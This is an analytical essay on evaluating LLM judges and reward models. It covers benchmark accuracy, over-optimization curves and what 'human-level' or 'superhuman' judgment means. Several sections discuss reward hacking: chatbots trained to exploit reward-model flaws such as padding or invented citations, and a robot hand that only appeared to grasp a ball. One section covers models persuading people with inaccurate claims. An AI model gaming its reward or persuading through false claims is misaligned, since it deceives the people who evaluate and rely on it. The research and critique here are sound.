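| Area | INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B (reward model) | Claude Opus 4 (prompted judge) |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 74.1% | 82.7% |
| Precise instructions | 41.9% | 41.9% |
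| Maths | 69.9% | 74.9% |
| Safety | 96.4% | 89.5% |
| Staying on topic | 90.3% | 86.2% |
| Questions with several right answers | 86.2% | 83.7% |
| Average | 76.5% | 76.5% |

The average weights each area equally, which few applications do. If 80% of a developer's items were about facts and 20% about safety, these figures would give Claude Opus 4 an accuracy of 84% and the reward model 79%. With the proportions reversed, the reward model would lead by 92% to 88%.

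Sometimes the purpose of a judge is to find rare items. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) studies collections of sentence pairs in which one sentence is supposed to be more acceptable than the other. Native speakers reject some of the intended labels, and a benchmark's developers want to find those pairs. In a sample of 348 English pairs, only 19 were faulty, so a judge that approved everything would be right 94.5% of the time but find none of the faulty pairs. Language models came close to this when they had to choose the more acceptable sentence. They found between 9% and 20% of the faulty pairs, while a single native speaker found 47%. Having the models rate each sentence separately raised their figure for the English pairs to between 38% and 52%, but a developer who deleted every pair this method flagged would also lose between 5% and 23%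 of the good ones.

A strong overall correlation can also hide weak agreement on some items, especially when the items form two distinct groups. In *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment*, the judges' scores correlated strongly with human scores overall, but much more weakly on pairs of database entries that matched. The two annotators gave the matching pairs an average of 9.8 out of 10 and the other pairs 1.9. A judge that gave every match 10 and every non-match 2 would therefore correlate strongly with the annotators overall, even though its scores wouldn't distinguish between pairs within either group.

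The low correlation on matches is weak evidence that the judges did badly there. The annotators, who were the paper's authors, gave all 50 matching pairs high scores, so there was almost no variation for the judges' scores to correlate with. The annotators' scores varied more on the 52 non-matching pairs, because they failed to give about 17% of them a low score.

In a larger test in the same paper, the judges saw an alignment system's decision about each pair and scored how well the evidence supported it. The probability that a correct decision received a higher score than an incorrect one ranged from 12% to 87%, depending on the dataset, system, judge and prompt, where 50% is chance. It would be hard to predict this range from the judges' kappa with the annotators, which was between 0.74 and 0.87 on the smaller sample. The best results were nearly perfect on a different task, in which the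 models predicted matches themselves without seeing the system's decision.

Judges can also repeat the same mistakes consistently. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small judge models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, score each of 300 answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100. LLaMA gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of answers, and Qwen for 92.3%. Their scores correlated at only 0.28 and 0.34 with the average of nine human raters, and were on average 23.0 and 9.5 points too high.

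Even these low correlations conceal large differences between subjects:

| Type of question | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Following instructions | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Maths | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| Reasoning | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Writing | 0.16 | 0.13 |

LLaMA's maths scores had almost no relation to the human ones. Each figure comes from only 60 answers, so small differences mean little, but the gap between LLaMA's results for facts and maths is too large to dismiss. The study has other limits. A small version of GPT-2, a model from 2019, wrote all the answers. Larger judges may do much better. The human raters' scores also correlated with each other at 0.967, which is unusually high for this kind of task.

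### Test items that are easier than the real ones

A test can cover the right subjects and still contain too many easy comparisons. In this invented example, two judges have the same score on a test in which 80% of the items are easy:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on easy items | 95% | 90% |
| Accuracy on hard items | 55% | 75% |
| Test with 80% easy items | 87% | 87% |
| Use with 20% easy items | 63% | 78% |

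This change in difficulty happens naturally as chatbots improve. A developer might validate a judge on answers from one strong and one weak chatbot, then use it to compare two versions of the strong one. The MT-Bench study found that a judge can agree with raters much less often on such close comparisons.

Malik and colleagues found that models that led the original RewardBench scored at least 20 points lower on their newer test. The drop is partly due to harder questions and partly due to the new test usually offering four answers instead of two. A judge that ranks the good answer above any one bad answer 90% of the time would rank it above all three bad answers only about 73% of the time if the comparisons were independent.

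The precise-instruction items are a clearer sign of difficulty, because a program can check whether an answer obeyed a rule such as avoiding the letter "u". The leading models scored between 35% and 66% on these items, where guessing would score 25%. Some of these models scored above 95% on safety, so their overall averages were a poor guide to how well they could check a simple rule. These results are from 2025, and newer judges may do better.

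Researchers may also make a test easier by giving the judge information that it won't have later. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* cites results from VerifyBench's developers in which withholding the reference answer lowered judges' accuracy by 5 to 18 percentage points. A judge validated with reference answers may therefore be much less reliable on new questions, where it has to work out the solution itself.

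### How training finds a reward model's errors

In an ordinary test, researchers choose the answers without knowing how the judge will score them. When developers train a chatbot against a reward model, the scores determine which answers the chatbot learns to give, and this exposes the reward model's errors.

The simplest way to optimize against a reward model is best-of-n sampling. A chatbot writes n answers to the same question, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Random error makes this selection less effective but not harmful. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, the real share of a high-scoring answer's apparent advantage is

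variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

With a quality variance of 1 and an error variance of 0.25, answers that score 2 points above the mean are, on average, 1.6 points above the mean in quality. Choosing higher-scoring answers still improves quality.

A rare systematic error is more dangerous. Imagine that one answer in 1,000 cites an invented food safety agency, and that the reward model always gives such answers its highest score. Only about 0.2% of randomly chosen pairs would contain one, so the flaw would hardly affect the reward model's agreement with people. But the more answers the reward model can choose from, the more likely it is to find one:

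| Number of answers to choose from | Probability that the chosen answer has the flaw |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% |

Reinforcement learning can go further because it changes the chatbot. The chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The changed chatbot then writes new answers, and the cycle repeats. If an answer citing the invented agency gets a high score, the chatbot becomes more likely to cite the agency again, and each repetition gives training another chance to reinforce it.

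A human rater with the same test accuracy may still judge these answers correctly. Training pushes answers toward whatever the reward model overrates, but nobody has optimized them against this particular person. Both will overrate some flawed answers, since reward models learn biases from people, but the model will also overrate some that the person doesn't. A person's random slips, such as those caused by tiredness, are also hard to exploit because they don't recur reliably.

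### Early reward models at human agreement

Stiennon and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained reward models on human choices between summaries of Reddit posts. Their larger reward model agreed with raters about as often as the raters agreed with each other:

| Source of both summaries | Two raters | Rater and reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Small model trained to imitate human summaries | 68.6% | 70.8% |
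| Larger model trained to imitate human summaries | 70.8% | 69.7% |
| Model trained against a reward model | 60.4% | 62.3% |

The last row shows that a reward model can judge about as well as people even on outputs produced by training, at least when the training is restrained. However, the human figure in that row has a large uncertainty of about six points.

The researchers also looked for particular weaknesses by asking people to improve summaries with small edits, then testing whether the reward model and a separate group of raters preferred the improved versions. The reward model preferred them 83.7% of the time and the raters 85.6%, a gap of about two points. When the edit made a summary shorter, the gap grew to ten points (66.0% against 76.2%). When the edit made it longer, the reward model did slightly better than the raters. A chatbot trained with this reward model could therefore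 score higher by adding padding that people would rather cut.

Other weaknesses differed between reward models. The larger one preferred a post's title repeated twice to the title alone in about 42% of cases, while a smaller one did so in 15%. But for posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, the smaller model preferred summaries that ended with a pointless request for advice about 66% of the time, compared with 25% for the larger model.

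Stiennon and colleagues tested how heavily they could train summarizers against a reward model before its scores became unreliable. They used an earlier version of their reward model and trained some summarizers much more heavily than others. People preferred the lightly trained summarizers to the original. With heavier training, the summaries got worse while the predicted preference for them kept rising, until the reward model tended to give higher scores to summaries people liked less. Because they tested an earlier version, the result doesn't prove that the final reward model would have failed at the same point.

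OpenAI's InstructGPT project found similar agreement on a wider range of tasks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reports that the raters who supplied the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. The reward models predicted those raters' choices with 72.4% accuracy, and the choices of raters left out of training with 69.6% accuracy. By the usual argument from agreement, these reward models were close to human level. The researchers still penalized the chatbot for moving too far from its original answers, to limit over-optimization of the reward model.

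### The over-optimization curves

Measuring over-optimization with people is expensive because each stage of training needs new human ratings. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by replacing people with a large "gold" reward model, which labelled 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of these comparisons, optimized chatbots against the proxies, and used the gold model to measure whether the answers improved.

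The gold score first rose and then fell, even as the proxy score continued to rise. For best-of-n sampling, the curve followed

R = d(α − βd)

R is the improvement in the gold score, and the distance d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the chatbot's answers have moved from their original distribution. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The improvement peaks at d = α/(2β) and disappears at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with log d in place of the last d.

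Random error like that in the earlier example cannot explain the fall, because the gold score would still rise with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length far past the point where it helps.

One of their results counts against the idea that equal test scores hide different weaknesses. Proxies with the same loss on ordinary test data seemed to hold up about equally well against optimization, whether they reached that loss through size or more data. The researchers call this weak evidence. The proxies also shared an architecture and a source of labels, so their errors were probably similar, whereas a person and a reward model have much less in common. Test loss is also more informative than agreement, since it penalizes misplaced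 confidence as well as wrong answers.

### Does accuracy predict the result of training?

More recently, Malik and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated strongly with the quality of the answers it chose in best-of-n sampling. Accuracy predicted the results of reinforcement learning less reliably. Results could get much worse when the reward model and the chatbot came from different model families, so a developer can't choose a reward model by its score alone.

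Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, identify another reason for the weaker link. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but training also depends on how far apart they are. A reward model could rank every answer correctly and still give them all nearly the same score, leaving the chatbot little signal to learn from. The paper proves that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to v^(−1/3), where v is the variance of the scores over the chatbot's likely answers. Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum time tenfold.

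An inaccurate reward model can even train a chatbot faster than a perfectly accurate one. For example, a reward model might score the best of ten answers far above the rest but reverse the order of the other nine. It would rank only 9 of the 45 pairs correctly, or 20%, yet training against it would lead directly to the best answer. The proof that a less accurate reward model can train faster uses a simplified chatbot with a separate adjustable number for every answer, but Razin and colleagues report that experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters fit the theory. How much the rewards vary also depends on which answers a chatbot tends to give, so the best reward model for one chatbot may be a poor choice for another.

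The safe amount of optimization also depends on how much data the reward model learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-and-proxy design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable improvement grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimization brings no more real improvement and may exploit errors. Extra data raises this limit slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which increases the achievable improvement by only about 41%. The formula fitted the experiments closely, but the gold standard was again a model, so neither this study nor Gao's captures mistakes in the human choices themselves.

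### Whether people are easier or harder to exploit

Defenders of judge models can fairly reply that people have systematic biases too. Stiennon and colleagues describe an earlier project in which raters gave high marks to summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball when it wasn't. In both cases, training produced behavior that people overrated. If developers could train a chatbot directly on a million ratings from a person, the training would probably expose many more such weaknesses.

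This reply is right that human approval isn't a safe target for unlimited optimization, but a judge model and a person with the same test accuracy may still differ in how easy they are to exploit. Either could be more robust. A judge model might accept a repeated title that no careful reader would, while a tired person might miss an error in the tenth paragraph of a proof.

To settle the question, researchers would need to have a judge model and human raters choose from equally large sets of answers, then check their choices against correct answers. They could start with a judge and a group of raters who are equally accurate on randomly chosen pairs. A chatbot would write 64 answers to each of 200 questions whose answers experts can verify. The judge and the raters would each pick a winner for every question through a knockout tournament, which takes 63 comparisons per question, or 12,600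 in total. The experts would check the winners without knowing who had chosen them. Smaller tournaments of 4 and 16 answers would show how accuracy changes as selection becomes stronger. If the judge's winners were right as often as the raters' at every size, the reply would hold for this amount of selection. If the judge fell behind as the tournaments grew, it would have a weakness that the test on random pairs had missed.

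Stiennon and colleagues did half of this comparison when they had people assess summaries optimized against a reward model. They didn't optimize summaries against human judges to the same degree, and they used human preference as the standard, so the human judges could not come out worse than the model. The tournament would correct both problems, but it would still apply little optimization pressure. A flaw that occurs once in 100,000 answers would probably not appear among the 12,800 in the experiment, but a long training run could make it common. Optimizing that hard against people would require far more human ratings, or a simulated rater whose errors might differ from a real person's.

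## What "human-level" and "superhuman" evaluation can mean

Checking a judge's choices against correct answers tests one kind of human-level judgment, which is accuracy. The term has at least four other meanings, and a model can reach human level in one sense while falling far short in another:

| Meaning | Test | What "superhuman" would mean | Where it stops making sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement: the model can stand in for one more rater from a given pool | A replacement test | The model is worth several raters from the pool | When nobody specifies the pool |
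| Prediction: it predicts what a population will say better than a single member does | Forecasts scored against a large new sample of people | It forecasts better than the best human forecasters | When the population's opinion isn't what matters |
| Accuracy: it is right more often than experts | Answers that someone checks later | It makes fewer mistakes than the best experts | When no later fact can settle the question |
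| Acceptance: experts adopt its verdicts after hearing its reasons | Experts who first disagreed reconsider | Experts give up their own verdicts for the model's more often than for a colleague's | When experts can't check the reasons |
| The whole job: it also chooses criteria, notices bad questions and revises standards | Planted flaws and trials of new criteria | Its criteria and revisions work better than the experts' | When people disagree about what the judging is for |

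The meaning of "human-level" or "superhuman" matters a great deal, as three cases show. When a radiologist decides whether a small shadow on a chest scan is cancer, a biopsy can settle the question. Nothing comparable could settle whether a joke is funny when a magazine editor has to decide, and a teacher's grade on an essay falls somewhere in between.

### The dispute over human parity in translation

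Machine translation researchers argued about human-level performance in 2018, after Microsoft claimed "human parity" for a system that translated news from Chinese to English. The claim was about a translator rather than a judge, but the evidence for it was human ratings. Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018), in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, defined parity as no statistically significant difference between people's quality scores for the machine's translations and for human ones. Bilingual crowd workers saw one sentence at a time and rated how accurately the translation conveyed its meaning, from 0 to 100. The best system averaged 69.0 and the human translators 68.5.

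Hassan and colleagues said that parity doesn't mean a translation is free of errors, and that their result might not apply to other languages or subjects. But their definition also makes parity easier to reach with less discerning raters, so a developer could reach it by hiring worse ones. Suppose the human translation is better for 60% of sentences. Raters who recognise the better translation 90% of the time will choose the human one for 58% of sentences, while raters who recognise it 60% of the time will choose it for 52%. With 200 comparisons, only the 58% is significantly different from an even split, so the less discerning raters' choices would count as parity.

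In *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018), Toral, Castilho and colleagues asked two professional translators and three bilingual researchers to rank some of the same translations. The professionals ranked the human translations significantly higher than those from Microsoft's system. The researchers also ranked the human translations higher, but the margin was smaller and not significant. The professionals agreed with each other more (a kappa of 0.254, against 0.130 among the researchers), although 0.254 is still low and two people can't represent a profession.

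Toral and colleagues also found a problem with the test material. Half of the Chinese sentences had been translated from English, and translated text tends to be simpler. On those sentences, the machine scored slightly higher than the human translators, though not significantly. On sentences originally written in Chinese, the human translators scored significantly higher.

The amount of context also affected the judgments. In Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020), *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, professional translators chose which of two translations conveyed the meaning better. For isolated sentences, they chose the machine's translation 49.5% of the time and the human one 41.4%, a difference that was not significant. For whole articles, they chose the machine's 37.0% of the time and the human one 52.0%, a significant difference. Excluding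 ties, the human translators' share rose from 45.5% for sentences to 58.4% for articles. That change is about 2.5 standard errors if the judgments are independent, so it is probably not due to chance.

In one of the articles, the machine called an event the "Ullambana Cultural Festival" in one sentence and the "Python Cultural Festival" in the next. Someone who rates each sentence separately can't see that the name has changed.

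Translation systems have improved greatly since 2018, so these studies aren't evidence about current systems. But they show that a claim of parity is incomplete unless it specifies the raters, the material and the context. A model that grades essays at "human level" might match crowd workers who see one paragraph, or teachers who have read the whole essay and know what the class was studying.

Poibeau (2022), in *On "Human Parity" and "Super Human Performance" in Machine Translation Evaluation*, objects to both terms, partly because human translation involves much more than what automatic systems do. This is a good objection to a claim about a translator's whole job, but a weaker one to a claim that a system matches certain raters' scores under stated conditions.

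### Replacing a rater and predicting a population

In its narrowest sense, "human-level" means that a model can replace one of the human annotators. A hospital that has two radiologists read every scan might use a model as the second reader if the model passes a replacement test against the hospital's own staff. An exam board could do the same with its essay markers, and a magazine with the people who read submitted jokes. The result applies only to the group of people in the test. "Superhuman" means little here, because even if rater equivalence showed that a model performs as well as five of the magazine's readers combined, five readers are still an ordinary human panel.

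Prediction is different because the model forecasts what a large group will say. Suppose 70% of a magazine's subscribers would find a joke funny and a model predicts 65%. If we treat one subscriber's own reaction as a forecast for the whole group, it amounts to either 100% or 0%, so it is off by 30 or 70 points, while the model is off by 5. The model looks far better than a person, but the subscriber was only reporting whether she found the joke funny. If asked what percentage of subscribers would find it funny, she might have guessed 60%.

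A fair test therefore asks people and the model the same question and scores their forecasts against a new sample of subscribers. In the MT-Bench and AlpacaEval comparisons, raters chose the answer they preferred themselves instead of predicting what others would choose, so a model could match other people's choices more often than the raters did without being better than people who were trying to predict them.

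A model may well beat editors in a fair test too, since it can learn from far more reactions than any editor sees. Superhuman prediction of taste is a coherent idea, but predicting taste better than people do doesn't make a model a better judge of quality. Similarly, a pollster can predict an election better than any voter without being a better judge of who should win.

Predicting the average grade that many teachers would give an essay is useful because the pupil's grade would then depend less on who marks it. But predicting what most radiologists would say about a scan is the wrong goal, because most of them might overlook the same tumour.

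Predictions also apply only to a particular population. Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), observed that comedy is hard to transfer from one age or nation to another. French and English audiences of his time did not enjoy comedies by Terence and Machiavelli in which the heroine never appears on stage. A model trained on what one audience finds funny may therefore be poor at predicting what a different audience will laugh at.

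### Accuracy when someone can check the answer

"Superhuman" is clearest when a correct answer will eventually be available. For example, a model and a group of radiologists can read the same scans, and biopsies or later check-ups then show who was right. But the researchers have to obtain those answers independently of both the model's and the radiologists' readings.

For example, suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have a tumour. A radiologist finds 40 of the tumours. The model finds 45, including 38 that the radiologist also found. If the hospital performs biopsies only on patients whom the radiologist flags, it will know about 40 tumours:

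| | Share found by the radiologist | Share found by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Biopsies only for patients the radiologist flags | 100% | 95% |
| Follow-up of all patients | 80% | 90% |

A model that is more accurate than a human reader can seem worse if the hospital never discovers the tumours that only the model found. Researchers also need to count false alarms, since a model that flags every patient will find every tumour.

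An examiner can check some aspects of an essay, such as whether it misquotes a source or contradicts itself. If a school uses grades to predict who will do well at university, it can wait three years and compare the predictions with the results. That would show which judge predicts success better, but not which recognises good writing better. A judge that guessed a family's income from a pupil's vocabulary might predict university results well and still grade essays badly.

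An editor can check whether a joke is stolen, but the only evidence of whether it is funny is how people react. Judging whether it is funny therefore means predicting those reactions.

### Whether anyone can be superhuman about taste

Hume retells a story from *Don Quixote* in which a judgment of taste turns out to be checkable. Two men taste a cask of wine that is supposed to be excellent. Both think it is good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather strap. Both men had tasted something that was really there, but they would have scored badly on a measure of agreement because they named different flaws and nobody else noticed either.

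The key doesn't prove that a trace of leather makes wine worse, though. A model might detect more than people do, or predict their reactions better, but to say that it has better taste we need a standard other than people's verdicts. Hume describes a philosophy that denies there is one, because a feeling doesn't refer to anything beyond itself. On this view, a thousand people can feel differently about the same poem and all be right. He replies that nobody believes this when the difference in quality is large. If someone ranked the minor poet Ogilby with Milton, people would find it as absurd as calling a molehill a mountain.

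Hume's standard is the joint verdict of "true judges", people with good sense, delicate perception and long practice who have compared many works and are free from prejudice. A model could compare more essays than a teacher reads in a lifetime. It would have more trouble with prejudice, because many judge models favour long or flattering answers. It is also unclear whether a model has anything like the pleasure a true judge feels.

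Even a model with all these qualities could not do better than the standard. If the joint verdict of true judges defines good taste, a model that disagrees with it is wrong by definition. At most, the model could predict the joint verdict better than a single true judge does. That would still be predicting the judgments of a population, though a more carefully chosen one.

If Hume is right about taste, a model wouldn't be the truest judge of essays just because it perceives more finely than any person. He bases the rules of art on what people have found pleasing, and argues that if supposed faults please people, they aren't faults. By the same reasoning, a rhythmic flaw that a model detects but no reader could ever notice, even with help, doesn't make an essay worse for human readers.

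The main objection to Hume's standard is that we may be unable to identify the true judges without already knowing which works are good. If we choose critics because they admire Milton, their praise is not evidence that Milton is good. Hume raises this problem himself and answers that whether someone has good sense or is free from prejudice is a question of fact, even if people disagree about it.

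This works well for delicate perception. Researchers could add a trace of iron to some glasses of wine, or change one word in a punchline, and see who notices. It works less well for prejudice, because people who disagree about a work often disagree about the critics too. A critic who dislikes cruel jokes may seem principled to one reader and prejudiced to another. Hume also accepts that some differences are blameless. A reader might prefer Ovid at twenty and Tacitus at fifty without being wrong at either age, and no standard can decide between the two preferences. Differences in sense of humour are probably blameless more often than differences of opinion about essays.

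The philosopher Roderick Firth proposed a more demanding standard for ethics in his 1952 article *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer*. His ideal observer knows all the non-ethical facts, can vividly imagine every experience involved, and is impartial and consistent. An act is right if such an observer would approve of it. Kawall's *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories* (2006) notes that similar accounts of aesthetic qualities are common. On such an account, a joke is funny if it would amuse an ideal observer. This standard does allow for superhuman taste, because a model's verdicts could be closer to the observer's than any person's.

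The main objection is that we can't know what the ideal observer would think. Kawall discusses versions of it from Geoffrey Sayre-McCord and Linda Zagzebski, who argue that people can neither take up such a viewpoint nor anticipate the observer's reactions. He replies that we can predict the reactions of a being whose viewpoint we don't share, as we can with a bat even though we lack echolocation. In ordinary cases we know enough to be confident of the observer's reaction, for example that it would condemn torture. He adds that we can know something without being certain of it, and without knowing that we know it.

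This is a reasonable defence of moral knowledge, but it doesn't help a developer prove that a judge model is superhuman. We can check predictions about bats by watching them, but we can't watch the ideal observer, so even if a model might predict its judgments reliably, the developer couldn't demonstrate this. Jokes create a further difficulty, because many of them depend on surprise and an observer who knows everything can't be surprised.

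A more modest standard is what people themselves would think under better conditions. *On the limits of idealized values*, an essay on theories of this kind, points out that we already ask what we would think if we understood a situation better or weren't blinded by emotion. Developers can test a version of this by asking teachers for a quick choice between two essays, then having them read both carefully a week later and choose again. If a model predicts the careful choices better than the quick choices do, it is a better guide to the teachers' considered taste than their first impressions.

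This is probably the strongest sense in which a model can be a better judge of people's taste than they are. The model is still predicting human verdicts, and those verdicts depend on which conditions count as better. More time to read seems harmless, but a persuasive explanation of why one essay is better might improve or distort a teacher's judgment.

### Verdicts that experts accept

Hume thought argument could settle some disputes about taste. If we show a bad critic a principle in works he already admires, and then show that it applies to the work he is judging, he has to admit he missed something. A judge model can try the same approach by pointing out a faint shadow behind a rib, or a sentence in an essay that contradicts the introduction, so that the expert can look again. It can also explain an allusion in a joke that the editor missed, though the explanation will seldom make the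 editor find the joke funny.

Under this test, a model can get credit for correcting a mistake that most experts share, whereas measures of agreement would penalise it. But experts may accept an argument because it is persuasive rather than correct, which may also be why raters in the MT-Bench study changed their choices after reading GPT-4's explanations.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence of how large this problem could be. Language models and people tried to change online participants' opinions on British policy questions. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, who had researched the issues in advance and were paid more for being more persuasive. On a 100-point scale of agreement, the models shifted opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

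Much of this advantage seems to come from the amount of information the models gave. They wrote 294 words per reply on average, and the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against the AI that beat them. Across 13 experimental conditions, the average number of factual claims in a conversation explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims explained 75%. People were also very bad at noticing false claims. Their sense that their partner had lied or made things up had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

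The participants were not experts, and policy questions often have no correct answer. A radiologist can check a claim about a scan much more easily than a member of the public can check dozens of claims about a policy. The study also linked claims to persuasion by comparing averages, and its limits on the model changed the length and speed of replies at the same time. The study does show that when people can't check what a model tells them, their agreement may reflect its persuasiveness more than its accuracy, but it doesn't show that experts' acceptance is worthless.

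What matters is how much more often experts accept the model's verdict when it is right than when it is wrong. Suppose radiologists initially disagree with two models on 100 scans each, and biopsies later show that each model was right on 60 of them:

| | Model with long, persuasive explanations | Model with short, checkable explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted when the model is right | 54 of 60 | 48 of 60 |
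| Accepted when the model is wrong | 32 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Total accepted | 86 | 52 |
| Share of accepted verdicts that are right | 63% | 92% |

The radiologists accept the first model's verdicts far more often than the second's. But their acceptance is hardly any evidence that a verdict from the first model is right, because it raises the probability only from 60% to 63%. The second model's accepted verdicts are much more reliable.

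Essays and jokes have no equivalent of a biopsy to check a verdict against, so researchers would need another way to separate good reasons from persuasive ones. They could have the model argue for its real verdict in a random half of the cases and for the opposite verdict in the other half. If teachers accept both equally often, their acceptance is no evidence for the verdict. If they accept the real verdicts much more often, the reasons probably matter, although the model may simply write better arguments for verdicts it actually reached. Limiting the length of explanations would make teachers less likely to be swayed by the amount of text.

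Researchers could also ask the experts again later. Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with 2,782 participants, typically 10 months after the conversation. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. Much of the apparent acceptance right after an explanation may therefore be temporary. A lasting change of mind is better evidence that the experts were convinced, but a false claim can also have a lasting effect.

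A model would be superhuman in this sense if experts switched from their own verdicts to the model's more often than to a colleague's, under the same limits on length and time. Calling its judgment better would also require evidence that the experts could tell good reasons from bad ones.

### The whole job of judging

The tests so far give the model a question and a set of possible answers. Experts also have to decide whether the question is the right one. A radiologist may notice that a scan belongs to another patient, and a teacher may realise that an essay question contains a false premise. An editor may find a joke funny but see that it is wrong for an issue about bereavement.

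The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb draw a distinction in *Prediction Machines* (2018) that helps to separate these tasks. Prediction supplies missing information, such as the probability that a shadow is cancer. Judgment determines how much each possible outcome matters. If p is the probability of cancer, and we ignore the cost of biopsies that do find a tumour, a biopsy is worthwhile when

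p × (harm of missing a tumour) > (1 − p) × (harm of an unnecessary biopsy)

If missing a tumour is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, the patient should have a biopsy whenever the probability is above 5%. If it is only four times as bad, the threshold is 20%. Even when a model correctly gives a probability of 10%, doctors can't decide whether to do a biopsy until someone judges how bad each mistake would be.

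A model can learn to predict that judgment too. If patients usually choose a biopsy when the risk is 8% and decline it when the risk is 4%, the model can infer that their threshold is between the two and apply it to the next patient. Reward models work in a similar way.

This reply is convincing for routine decisions that people have made many times, but past choices don't always reveal what people value. Doctors who fear lawsuits may order biopsies at a risk of 2%, and a model might infer that patients care more about missed tumours than they do. Circumstances also change. If a new drug makes late-stage tumours much easier to treat, the old threshold will be too low. A model might predict how doctors and patients will revise it, but developers can check this prediction only if people think the question through themselves. If everyone just adopts the model's suggestion, the prediction will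 come true whether or not the new threshold is sensible. A model that has learned people's preferences can therefore replace much of judgment with prediction, but someone still has to make the judgments it predicts.

Developers can test some parts of the whole job directly. They could add a few flawed items to a set of ordinary ones, such as scans with the wrong patient's name or essay questions with a false premise, and count how often the model and the experts notice the flaws. They should also count how often each objects to items without flaws. Because the developers planted the flaws, they know the correct answers, so the results could clearly show that a model is superhuman at finding them. A judge that can only answer "A" or "B" cannot report a bad question, so the test must also let it say that neither answer makes sense.

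Choosing and revising criteria is harder to test. Hospitals could try the model's rules for biopsies and the experts' rules, then compare how many tumours each set finds and how many unnecessary biopsies it causes. If the model's rules did better on both counts and nothing else got worse, they would be the better rules. If they found more tumours but caused more unnecessary biopsies, the hospitals would again have to judge how much each outcome matters.

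Teachers would first have to agree on what essay grades are for. One school may want to reward careful argument and another an original voice, and a marking scheme that suits one could be bad for the other. If a model wrote a better scheme for each school's stated purpose, teachers could reasonably call it superhuman at designing marking schemes. They would have less reason to do so if the model also chose the purpose, unless they came to accept the reasons for that choice.

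Comedy may be the hardest case because comedians can change what audiences find funny. Suppose a new style of joke fails with its first audience but becomes popular five years later. A model that perfectly predicted the first audience's reaction would have rejected the joke, while a judge who saw its promise would have seemed wrong until the style caught on. To find out which was right, the magazine's editor would have to publish some jokes that the model predicted would fail.
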